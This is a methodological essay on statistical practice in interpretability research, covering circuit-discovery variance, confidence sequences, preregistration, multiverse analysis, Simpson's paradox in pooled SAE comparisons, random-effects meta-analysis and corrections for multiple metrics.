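They first computed exact causal scores in GPT-2 small. To score a connection on one sentence, they replaced the activation passing along that connection with its value on an altered sentence and measured the change in the model's output. Even these exact scores varied between sentences, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. Exact scores require separate runs of the model for every connection, so most circuit discovery methods use faster approximations based on gradients. With one such approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the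 mean.

An average can be reliable even when scores vary between sentences. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 sentences has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But when a method keeps only the highest-scoring connections, slightly different prompts can change which ones it keeps, because many connections have similar averages near the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues measured this by drawing 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts and running the whole discovery procedure on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means that about 72% of each circuit's connections also appear in the other. The average was higher for newly generated datasets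 (0.79) and rephrased prompts (0.80), but the rephrasing experiment covered only two of the three tasks, so its average isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The method's settings also mattered. In one task, the model must complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, two variants of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for this task, with only three in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so this measure of quality gave almost no reason to prefer either.

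On the Mary-and-John task, two circuits of nine and six connections shared only one. This even smaller overlap is less informative because each circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither was a good account of the model's behaviour.

The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets exceeds 0.8. This standard is much harder for small circuits to meet. Replacing one connection in a circuit of seven lowers the index to 6/8 = 0.75, while replacing ten in a circuit of 100 still leaves it at 0.82.

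Some of this variance comes from the approximation, and better methods can reduce it. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examined EAP-IG, a version of EAP that moves the input from the altered sentence to the original in small steps. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a connection's activation. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Their replacement, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step and sums the results.

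Suppose a connection's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays constant. The gradient is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The connection has changed the output by 2, which is the score CEAP gives it (2 × 1 + 0 × 0). EAP-IG gives it a score of 1 (1 × (2 + 0)/2), because it weights the gradients from both halves equally even though the activation doesn't change in the second.

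The researchers tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four models and three tasks, running each method on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about equally faithful.

They couldn't remove the variance from rephrasing in the same way. When they found a circuit for each sentence separately, sentences built on different templates often had different circuits. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups with almost no overlap. The template is therefore part of the estimand. Resampling prompts from one template can show how precisely a method finds that template's circuit, but not whether the circuit applies to the task in general.

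*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it "impossible" to find one comprehensive circuit for a task in its conference abstract, but says in the preprint that this "may be challenging". The paper's evidence supports the weaker wording, because it covers a few simple tasks in small models.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A researcher who has fixed the prompts, judge and method can still choose when to stop collecting data. Suppose someone compares two circuits on 100 prompts, finds no significant difference, runs 100 more and tests again, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. Each test is another chance for random variation to push p below the threshold, and the researcher never collects the extra data that might show the result was luck.

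If the two circuits are equally good, one test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing after each equal batch of data raises that chance to about 8% with two batches, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. A researcher with unlimited data and patience would eventually find a significant difference every time.

An ordinary confidence interval has the same weakness, because its 95% guarantee holds only for one sample size chosen in advance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes using a confidence sequence instead. This gives an interval at every sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all these intervals contain the true value. The researcher can then check the result after every prompt and stop at any time.

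The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes. For scores between 0 and 1, an ordinary interval that is valid for any distribution extends

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

on either side of the average, where n is the number of observations and δ is the permitted error, here 0.05. The confidence sequence replaces δ with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller errors add up to exactly δ over all values of n, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong is at most 5%. The price is a wider interval. At n = 2,000, the half-width rises from 0.030 to 0.070.

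A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the true average, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the observations will differ from that candidate. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. At any moment, the interval contains the candidates whose gamblers have not yet reached 20 units. When the observations vary little, gamblers betting against wrong candidates win quickly, so the interval shrinks fast.

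Asiaee applied both versions to circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that returned when the circuit's activations were restored. After 2,000 prompts, the half-widths were about 0.070 for the simple version and 0.005 for the betting version. The simple version took 1,875 prompts to show that the 13-head circuit recovered at least 90% of the preference, while the betting version took 102.

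In a separate test, a program checked the interval after every ten observations, up to 2,000, and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The nominal 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs. An ordinary 95% interval checked 200 times would exclude the true value at least once in roughly 40% of runs.

The method also requires the researcher to state which interventions the average covers, and this choice can change the result. The same paper compared ways of compressing a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The test swapped some of the network's internal values between two images and checked whether the compressed network still gave the same answer as the original. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, one method that kept 128 of 512 units agreed with the original 95.6% of the time and another 91.7%. With a 50% chance,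 the figures were 48.3% and 49.3%, too close to separate. A confidence sequence is valid for either test, so the researcher has to choose between them on other grounds.

Confidence sequences are practical for prompts, which are easy to run in large numbers, but much less so for training runs. With ten observations, the simple version of a confidence sequence has a half-width of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. When there are only a few runs, it is better to fix their number in advance.

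### Preregistration

Researchers can fix the other choices in advance by preregistering the study, which means filing a dated public record of the hypothesis, data and analysis before seeing the results. A preregistration for comparing two SAE recipes would list the base models and layers, the number of training seeds, the corpus, the judge and its instructions, the rule for excluding latents that never activate, the primary metric and the statistical test. Readers can then check the paper against the plan to see, for example, whether the researchers changed their primary metric after the results came in (known as outcome switching).

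Preregistration works only if the results are still unknown. Someone who already knows how two public SAEs score can preregister a prediction that is bound to succeed, so the registered test needs new training seeds, new prompts or a new base model.

The best evidence on whether preregistration changes results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

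The later trials also hint at the mechanism. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the 25 trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

Even so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, because registration and publication date coincide perfectly. Other changes around 2000 could explain the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found some other explanations less likely, since the share of trials with a placebo comparison barely changed (60% before, 64% after) and nearly all the later trials tested treatments that earlier research had already supported.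 They state that their design doesn't allow a causal conclusion.

The timing of registration is also a problem. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when a US law created the registry, so their investigators can't have registered an outcome before planning the trial. They may still have registered one before seeing the results.

In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) avoided much of the problem with dates by comparing trials of the same treatment within the same meta-analysis. Trials that registered late or not at all tended to find larger benefits. The ratio of their odds ratios to those of trials registered at the start was 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.02. If the properly registered trials of a drug found an odds ratio of 0.80 for death, the others would typically find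 about 0.65. The interval just includes 1, so the difference isn't statistically significant. Unregistered trials were also smaller, with a median of 87 patients against 242, and small trials often report larger effects for other reasons. After seeing this result, the researchers chose not to add more meta-analyses, because the result would have driven that decision.

Two earlier studies that they cite had conflicting results. In cardiology, registered trials were less likely to report positive findings. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, found that registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs were equally likely to favour the drug, and noted doubts that registration alone is enough to prevent selective reporting. The medical evidence as a whole suggests that registration reduces exaggerated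 results, but it doesn't establish how much. Any effect in interpretability could be quite different in size, since SAE researchers can rerun an evaluation in an afternoon and have far more chances to try alternatives than someone running a five-year trial.

People often object that preregistration would hamper exploratory research, and much of interpretability is exploratory. Kantamneni and colleagues found the latent for ungrammatical sentences by looking at what their SAE had learned, and nobody could have registered a test for it beforehand. A plan written too early can also lock researchers into a bad analysis, as would have happened in the paper on scoring rules if its authors had relied only on the planned test.

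The usual reply is that only confirmatory claims need preregistration. Researchers can explore freely, report what they find as exploratory, and then register one test of the most important claim on new data. They can also depart from the plan if they say so and explain why. This reply is convincing for the claim that one method beats another. By the time authors are ready to make that claim, they know both methods and have usually settled on a metric, so registering a final comparison with fresh seeds requires a page of writing and the extra training runs. The objection still partly holds when a single run is very expensive and no fresh test is possible, but the authors can then publish the comparison as an exploratory result.

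### Multiverse analysis

Preregistration stops results from influencing the evaluation choices, but a researcher who commits in advance to one corpus and one judge may still get a result that holds only for that pair.

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. Suppose a researcher could reasonably use any of four corpora, two judges, three wordings of the instructions and two ways of selecting examples. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 evaluations of the same trained SAEs. The paper would report the median and range of the difference between A and B, how many of the 48 evaluations favour each method, and how the results vary with each choice. If A leads by about 0.010 in all 24 evaluations with one judge and trails by 0.002 in all 24 with the other, the ranking depends on the judge.

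The 48 results all come from the same SAEs, so a claim about the recipes still needs several training seeds.

Méloux and colleagues came close to a multiverse analysis when they varied the resampling, the ablation, the scoring method and the rule for pruning connections together, and obtained many different circuits for one task. The autointerpretability experiments varied one choice at a time, so they can't show, for example, whether the corpus matters more with one explainer than with another. Crossing all their conditions would have required 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 160 evaluations of each SAE. The simpler design took about 24,000 calls to language models for Pythia alone, so a full multiverse analysis may have to use fewer latents or a random sample of the combinations.

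Researchers also have to choose which combinations are defensible, and that choice is flexible. They could add weak evaluations to hide an inconvenient pattern, or leave out those in which the new method loses. It therefore helps to preregister the list of combinations, as researchers have done for one study of circuits.

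## Pooling results across models, layers and sparsity levels

Comparing methods A and B across several base models, layers and sparsity levels gives a separate difference between them for each configuration. Papers often reduce these differences to one average. That average is easy to interpret only if both methods were tested on the same mix of configurations and the reader knows how much weight each configuration received. Otherwise, the average may reflect which configurations each method was tested on more than how well the methods work.

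### How pooling can reverse a result

Suppose researchers train ten SAEs with each of two methods, at two sparsity levels, and one level gives higher scores whichever method they use.

| Sparsity level | Runs of A | Average for A | Runs of B | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Harder | 2 | 0.70 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Both | 10 | 0.78 | 10 | 0.74 |

B is better by 0.02 at both levels, but A is better by 0.04 in the pooled average. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It happens because an average over groups of unequal size depends on the sizes. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that the paradox involves no logical contradiction.

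 The reversal is ordinary arithmetic, because an average over groups of unequal size depends on the sizes.

In the example, the easier level raises either method's score by 0.10, and A has 80% of its runs there while B has 20%. This imbalance gives A a lead of 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, which shrinks to 0.04 because A scores 0.02 lower than B at the same level. If A had six runs at the easier level and B had four, their pooled averages would be equal. A significance test on the pooled scores does not correct for this imbalance. If every run scored exactly its method's average for that level, A would be significantly better by an ordinary t-test on the 20 scores (t = 2.1, p = 0.048), and more runs in the same proportions would lower the p-value further.

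Pooling can also exaggerate a real lead. If A were better by 0.02 at both levels, the same imbalance would give it a pooled lead of 0.08. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists this as the amalgamation paradox, in which the pooled effect is larger or smaller than the effect in every subgroup. An exaggerated lead is harder to notice than a reversal because the better method still ranks first.

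The best-known real case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) gives overall admission rates of 44.5% for men and 30.4% for women. In most departments, women were admitted at about the same rate as men or a higher one, but they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

Unequal mixtures are one of two causes that *De-paradox Tree* (2026) distinguishes. The other is that the effect differs between subgroups, so that A really is better in some configurations and worse in others. Giving both methods the same mixture corrects the imbalance, but a single pooled result still isn't meaningful when the subgroups have opposite results.

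### Sparsity as a hidden difference

Comparisons between SAE architectures can easily end up at unequal sparsity, because each architecture controls sparsity differently. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compared eight architectures on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. At their default settings, the SAEs had L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808. Any gap between two of them could therefore come from the architecture or from the difference in sparsity, which was as large as 56-fold.

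Comparisons between SAEs need to control for sparsity as well as layer and width. *CE-Bench* (2025) scored 36 public SAEs from the same layer of Gemma 2, all with about 65,000 latents, and the scores still varied with sparsity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measured how reliably latents respond to texts similar to those that normally activate them, and found that wider SAEs did worse with every architecture tested.

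A statistical correction for sparsity works only if sparsity affects all methods alike. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one score rose with sparsity for two architectures (correlations above 0.85) but was only weakly related to it for TopK and BatchTopK. Some of these correlations rest on only three SAEs, so the exact values are unreliable. If the pattern is real, the gap between a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE depends on sparsity, so a paper has to state the sparsity at which it measured the gap.

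### Circuits of different sizes

Circuit size can distort a pooled result in the same way. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would reach the same conclusion. The question matters legally because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit could serve as evidence.

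The study, dated August 2026, used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. Mahale preregistered a grid of seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation, the source of the altered sentences, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine possible claims about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed).

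The plan contained 18,480 specifications, each a combination of choices. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit passed the size threshold in 8,279 of those, so 7,561 produced a claim.

Two specifications chosen at random led to different claims 73% of the time. If all nine claims had been equally common, the figure would have been 89%. The most common claim, from 41% of specifications, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers dominates. The second most common, from 28%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers dominates, which contradicts the first. Holding the evaluation metric constant, the most influential choice, lowered the rate of disagreement only to 59%. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04.

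Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes as a null baseline. Pooled over all sizes, the discovered circuits looked less stable than the random ones, with a flip rate of 0.73 compared to 0.68. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits looked more stable, with a flip rate of 0.27 compared to 0.42.

The pooled figures are misleading because about 79% of the pairs combine circuits of different sizes. Large random circuits are also trivially stable, because a random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks and so always produces the same claim. Nearly half of the usable specifications have circuits that large.

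| Connections in circuit | Usable specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

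The equal-size figures of 0.27 and 0.42 are averages that depend on how the sizes are weighted. Mahale counted every pair equally, which gives 53% of the weight to circuits of 10 connections and 36% to circuits of 10,000, where nothing flips. Counting the ten sizes equally gives 0.39 for discovered circuits and 0.36 for random ones, so the random circuits again score better. The results for each size are more informative than either average. Discovered circuits are more stable at every size up to 200 connections, and beyond that the random circuits are too uniform to be a useful null.

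Another preregistered result changed in the same way when circuits of the same size were compared. Mahale predicted that the claims would differ more than the circuits' behaviour, and the pooled data supported this. Claims differed in 73% of pairs, while one circuit got an example right and the other got it wrong about 40% of the time. The gap of 33 percentage points exceeded the preregistered threshold of 10. Within sizes, the gap was below the threshold at six of ten, and negative at five of those six.

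The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The study kept nearly all specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour degrades without the circuit, but only 22% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the usable specifications instead of the planned 25%, and the 73% depends on that accidental weighting. Its narrow confidence interval (72.5% to 73.8%) applies only to this grid, because the specifications are not a random sample of what analysts do.

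However, the instability does not depend on circuit size. The layers named still differed in 27% of pairs when the claim left out size and the comparison held it fixed.

### When the ranking changes with the base model

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) studied how results depend on the models used for testing. A model organism is a language model that researchers train to behave oddly, so that interpretability methods have something known to find. The team built 61 model organisms from two small base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, using seven training methods. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, others favoured Italian food, and others brought up submarines in military discussions.

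Odd behaviour is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a reference model. They then measured how well four interpretability methods exposed the behaviour, including the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

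The ranking of the seven training methods by ease of interpretation sometimes changed with the base model. For Italian food, OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings with both activation oracles and steering. The rankings differed substantially for the cake facts, and the results for submarines were mixed. More consistently, building the behaviour into the preference training that normally follows pretraining gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores on activation oracles and steering, regardless of base model.

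Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences between training methods. Retraining the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders barely changed the scores. But the interpretability methods rarely detected the cake facts, so the scores had little room to vary.

These rankings show that a method's score depends heavily on the test model, even after matching for the strength of the behaviour. An average over several behaviours in one base model is therefore weak evidence about another base model. The rankings compare ways to build test models, though, so they don't directly show one interpretability method beating another on OLMo and losing to it on Gemma. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built in many ways, and not treating the result from any single model as meaningful.

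### Matched configurations and whole curves

The most direct way to correct imbalance is to run both methods in the same configurations, with the same number of seeds in each, and take the difference between their scores within each configuration before averaging. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for example, used a balanced grid of 90 SAEs, with five architectures at six sparsity levels on each of three base models.

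Medical reviewers subtract first as well. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviews of clinical trials, describe a two-stage calculation. The reviewer first estimates the treatment's effect within each trial, then averages the effects:

average effect = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ,

where Yᵢ is the effect in trial i and Wᵢ is its weight. In the Simpson example, A's effect is −0.02 at both sparsity levels, so any choice of weights gives −0.02.

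Researchers also have to decide what to match. *From States to Dynamics* matched its eight SAEs on sparsity, but a reconstruction score still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. If the claim is that method A gives better SAEs at a given L0, matching on reconstruction as well would remove part of the advantage being measured. Researchers do need to match on both if the claim is that A's latents are easier to interpret at equal reconstruction. The same problem arises with circuit size. Mahale's specifications determined the size of the circuits, so comparing circuits of equal size leaves out that part of the specifications' effect.

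Matching L0 exactly is often impractical because some architectures control it only indirectly, through a penalty. Researchers can instead train each method at several sparsity levels, plot score against L0 and compare the curves at the same L0 values. The curves also show where the ranking changes, which a single average would not show.

The range of sparsity levels still affects a pooled comparison. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) introduced HierarchicalTopK, which trains one SAE to work at many sparsity levels. Up to an L0 of 128, the highest level it was trained on, it reconstructed activations at least as well as separately trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK kept improving from 128 to 512, so an average up to 512 would be less favourable to HierarchicalTopK than one that stops at 128. The paper notes that people rarely use such high values,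 which is a reasonable argument for stopping at 128 if researchers choose the range before seeing the curves. All the points on the HierarchicalTopK curve also come from one training run, so they count as one experimental unit.

### Fixed and random configurations

Before averaging the matched differences across configurations, researchers have to decide whether to treat the configurations as fixed or random. If they are fixed, the claim covers only the models, layers and sparsity levels tested, and the uncertainty comes from seeds and scoring. If they are random, the tested configurations represent a larger population, and the uncertainty also includes how much A's lead varies within that population.

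A random-effects model describes the second case. Let θᵢ be A's true lead in configuration i, and dᵢ the lead that the researchers measure, with standard error σᵢ. The model assumes

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²) and dᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σᵢ²),

where N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. The mean μ is A's average lead over the population of configurations. The between-configuration variance τ² measures how much the true lead varies from one configuration to another. If every configuration has the same standard error σ, a simple estimate of τ² is the variance of the measured leads minus σ². For example, if the leads have a standard deviation of 0.010 and each has a standard error of 0.006, τ is about √(0.010² − 0.006²) = 0.008. Researchers who train one seed per configuration have no direct estimate of σ from training, so they can't tell seed noise from real differences between configurations.

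A fixed-effect analysis usually weights each configuration by 1/σᵢ², while a random-effects analysis uses 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). Suppose a team runs many seeds on a small model and few on a large one, giving standard errors of 0.002 and 0.006. The fixed-effect average gives the small model nine times the weight of the large one. With τ = 0.008, the random-effects average gives it only about 1.5 times the weight.

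The confidence interval for μ shows how precisely the researchers know the average lead. It shrinks towards zero width as they add configurations, even if A loses in many of them. A prediction interval gives the range in which A's true lead in a new configuration is likely to fall. Deeks and colleagues give the formula

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²),

where M is the estimated mean, SE(M) is its standard error, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom for k configurations. More configurations make this interval settle at about 1.96τ on either side of μ instead of shrinking to nothing. If μ equals τ, A is worse in about one new configuration in six, however certain its average lead is.

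Medical researchers have often ignored variation in effects between trials. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, an article in the BMJ, examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model. In 26 of them, this variation was potentially moderate or large, which would make a fixed-effect confidence interval too narrow.

Several of the handbook's rules carry over to interpretability. Researchers should not choose between fixed-effect and random-effects models by testing whether the effects vary significantly. They should specify subgroups before seeing the results and should not drop a configuration because its result is unusual. If method A clearly wins in some configurations and loses in others, an average may mislead, and it may be better not to report one.

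The population is harder to define in interpretability than it appears from the formulas. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (2025) states the key assumption that new and observed effects are exchangeable. This means that nothing known in advance sets the new effects apart. Researchers usually pick small open models with public SAEs, so a prediction interval from those models does not apply to a model a hundred times larger. Users choose the sparsity level, so a curve describes its effect better than a random variance does. Base models and tasks are more natural candidates for random effects. Layers of the same model share its peculiarities, so testing ten layers in each of two models still gives a sample of only two independent models.

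The statistical model also has to let A's lead vary. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares methods for predicting the time until an event, gave each dataset its own random intercept to account for the dataset's difficulty. That intercept raises or lowers all methods together, so estimating τ² also requires a random effect for the difference between methods on each dataset.

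### Too few configurations for a prediction interval

Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies, because with fewer the interval can be far too wide or too narrow. Many interpretability papers test fewer base models than that. They can still report the result for each model or sparsity level and limit their claims to those tested.

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, studied pooled comparisons of methods that locate faults in large software systems. They compared each method's pooled lead over another with the standard deviation of that lead across systems. Among published methods, 14 of the 15 leads larger than this standard deviation held on every system, while six of the eight smaller leads reversed on at least one.

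That pattern is partly due to arithmetic. Each benchmark had only three or four systems, and if the average of four numbers is more than 1.5 times their standard deviation, none of them can be negative. A better test is to leave one system out of the calculation and check whether the rule predicts the result on that system. The rule did not help predict those results. The higher-ranked method lost on the left-out system in 4 of 19 cases when its lead exceeded the spread, and in 4 of 17 when it did not.

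Hu and colleagues suggest reporting the pooled difference with its interval, the number of systems on which a method wins, ties and loses, and its worst result. In one of their examples, a method leads by 0.135 on average (95% interval −0.041 to 0.300) and wins on three of four scenarios, but loses on the fourth by 0.154 (0.038 to 0.308). Someone whose system resembles the fourth scenario would choose the other method.

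### Ranks across datasets

Averaging differences assumes that a gain of 0.01 means the same thing for every model, layer and sparsity level. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) doubted that accuracies on unrelated datasets were comparable in this way, and warned that one extreme result can dominate an average. He recommended comparing ranks instead, and using the number of datasets as the sample size, regardless of how many examples each contains.

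To compare two methods, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test. The researcher ranks the differences between the methods' scores by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks separately for each method's wins. In Demšar's example, a tuned version of a classifier and the original had rank sums of 93 and 12 on 14 datasets. The smaller sum had to be 21 or less for significance at the 5% level, so the tuned version was significantly better.

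The sign test is simpler and only counts wins. With the two ties split evenly, the tuned version won on 11 of the 14 datasets. This is significant according to Demšar's table, which matches a normal approximation, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. The skip transcoder led in all five combinations that Paulo and colleagues tested, which gives an exact p-value of 0.06 even if the five are independent.

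For more than two methods, the Friedman test ranks them within each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a follow-up test treats two methods as different when their average ranks are at least

q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

apart, where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets and q is a constant that depends on k. With four methods and 14 datasets, the required gap is 1.25. Demšar's best and worst methods had average ranks of 1.96 and 3.14, a gap of 1.18, so the follow-up test could not separate even those, although the Friedman test had found a difference somewhere. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, later described more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

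Ranking methods within each configuration prevents the reversal in the Simpson example, because B ranks first at both sparsity levels. But ranks favour a method that usually wins by a little over one that occasionally wins by a lot, so researchers should use them only if by "better" they mean "wins more often".

Demšar also warned against counting only the wins that are individually significant. If method A beat method B on each of 1,000 independent datasets, but never by a significant margin, the count would be zero even though chance could hardly explain the result.

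## Comparing methods on several metrics

The calculations so far apply to one score at a time, but interpretability papers usually report several. SAEBench has eight metrics, many of them in several versions. With that many tests, at least one is likely to show a significant difference by chance. A metric may also not measure quality, in which case even a reliable win on it means little. Statistical corrections deal only with chance, so checking whether a metric measures quality takes experiments on the metric itself.

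### How often chance produces a win

Suppose methods A and B are equally good on every metric, and a researcher tests each metric at the 5% level. If the m metrics are independent, the chance that no test finds a difference is 0.95ᵐ, so the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. That is 34% for eight metrics, and 83% for the 34 scores that Chanin examined.

Half of these false differences would favour B. If we count only those that favour A, the chances fall to 18% and 58%. The US medicines regulator's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) also counts errors in only one direction, and gives a 22% chance of at least one false positive across ten measures of a drug's effect.

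In practice the metrics are not independent, because all the scores come from the same trained SAEs and one lucky training seed can raise several of them together. The table shows the chance of at least one significant difference when the test results for every pair of metrics are equally correlated.

| Correlation | 8 metrics | 34 metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 27% |
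| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Correlation between metrics makes false differences occur in clusters, but their average number is still 1.7 for 34 metrics in every row. A reader who sees A win on SCR top-10, top-20 and top-50 may count three confirmations, when one fluctuation could have produced all three wins.

### What it means to win on several metrics

The correction a researcher needs depends on the claim.

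| Claim | Correction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A wins on at least one metric | Holm's method, or a similar one, over all the metrics tested | More seeds, or only larger differences detected |
| A wins on the primary metric | None | A win on any other metric can't replace it |
| A wins on every metric | None | Much lower power |
| A wins on a composite score | None, if the formula is fixed in advance | The result depends on the weights |

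Claiming that a method is better because it wins on at least one of several metrics requires a correction, since each metric gives it another chance to succeed. The FDA gives the example of a burn treatment that might speed up healing or reduce scarring, where either effect would be enough. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with four metrics, a p-value has to be below 0.0125.

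Holm's method detects more and needs no extra assumptions. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The threshold can rise because, if the first difference is real, chance can produce a false win on only three other metrics. Suppose A leads B on four metrics with these p-values:

| Metric | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
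|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| RAVEL | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Significant |
| Autointerpretability | 0.030 | 0.025 | Not significant, so testing stops |
| Sparse probing | 0.040 | 0.05 | Not tested |

Only the first metric would pass under Bonferroni. Hochberg's method uses the same thresholds but starts from the largest p-value, and once one metric passes, so do all those with smaller p-values. Here the largest p-value, 0.040, is below 0.05, so all four pass. The FDA warns that Hochberg's method can produce too many false positives when tests are negatively correlated. This might apply to RAVEL's cause and isolation scores, which move in opposite directions from one evaluation seed to the next.

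Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's only after one test has come out significant. Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019), in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons in the analysis and sample size*, point out that both methods apply the same threshold to the smallest p-value, so they are equally likely to find at least one real effect.

Correcting for many metrics requires more training runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 16 seeds per method with a single metric. With a Bonferroni correction, it takes about 26 for eight metrics and 32 for 34 metrics. With five seeds per method, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.008, which is too high to be significant after correcting for eight metrics.

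A correction that uses the correlations between metrics would be less strict than Bonferroni. Vickerstaff and colleagues describe an ad hoc one, the Dubey/Armitage-Parmar method, which replaces each p-value with 1 − (1 − p)^g, where g = M^(1 − ρ), M is the number of metrics and ρ is a metric's average correlation with the others. With eight metrics and ρ = 0.5, g is 2.8 and a p-value of 0.015 becomes 0.042, while Bonferroni would make it 0.12. But if every pair of test results has a correlation of 0.5, this method gives a false win about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Resampling methods estimate the joint behaviour of the tests from the data instead of using such a formula, but the FDA notes that they usually need large samples, and a handful of seeds is too few.

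**One primary metric.** If researchers name one primary metric in advance, only one test can support their claim, so it can use the full 5% significance level. They can still test the other metrics in a fixed sequence, ranking all the metrics beforehand and testing each at 5% until one fails. The drawback is that an early failure can rule out a strong later result. In the FDA's example, the first p-value is 0.59 and the second is 0.001, so the second result doesn't count as significant, although Bonferroni would have accepted it.

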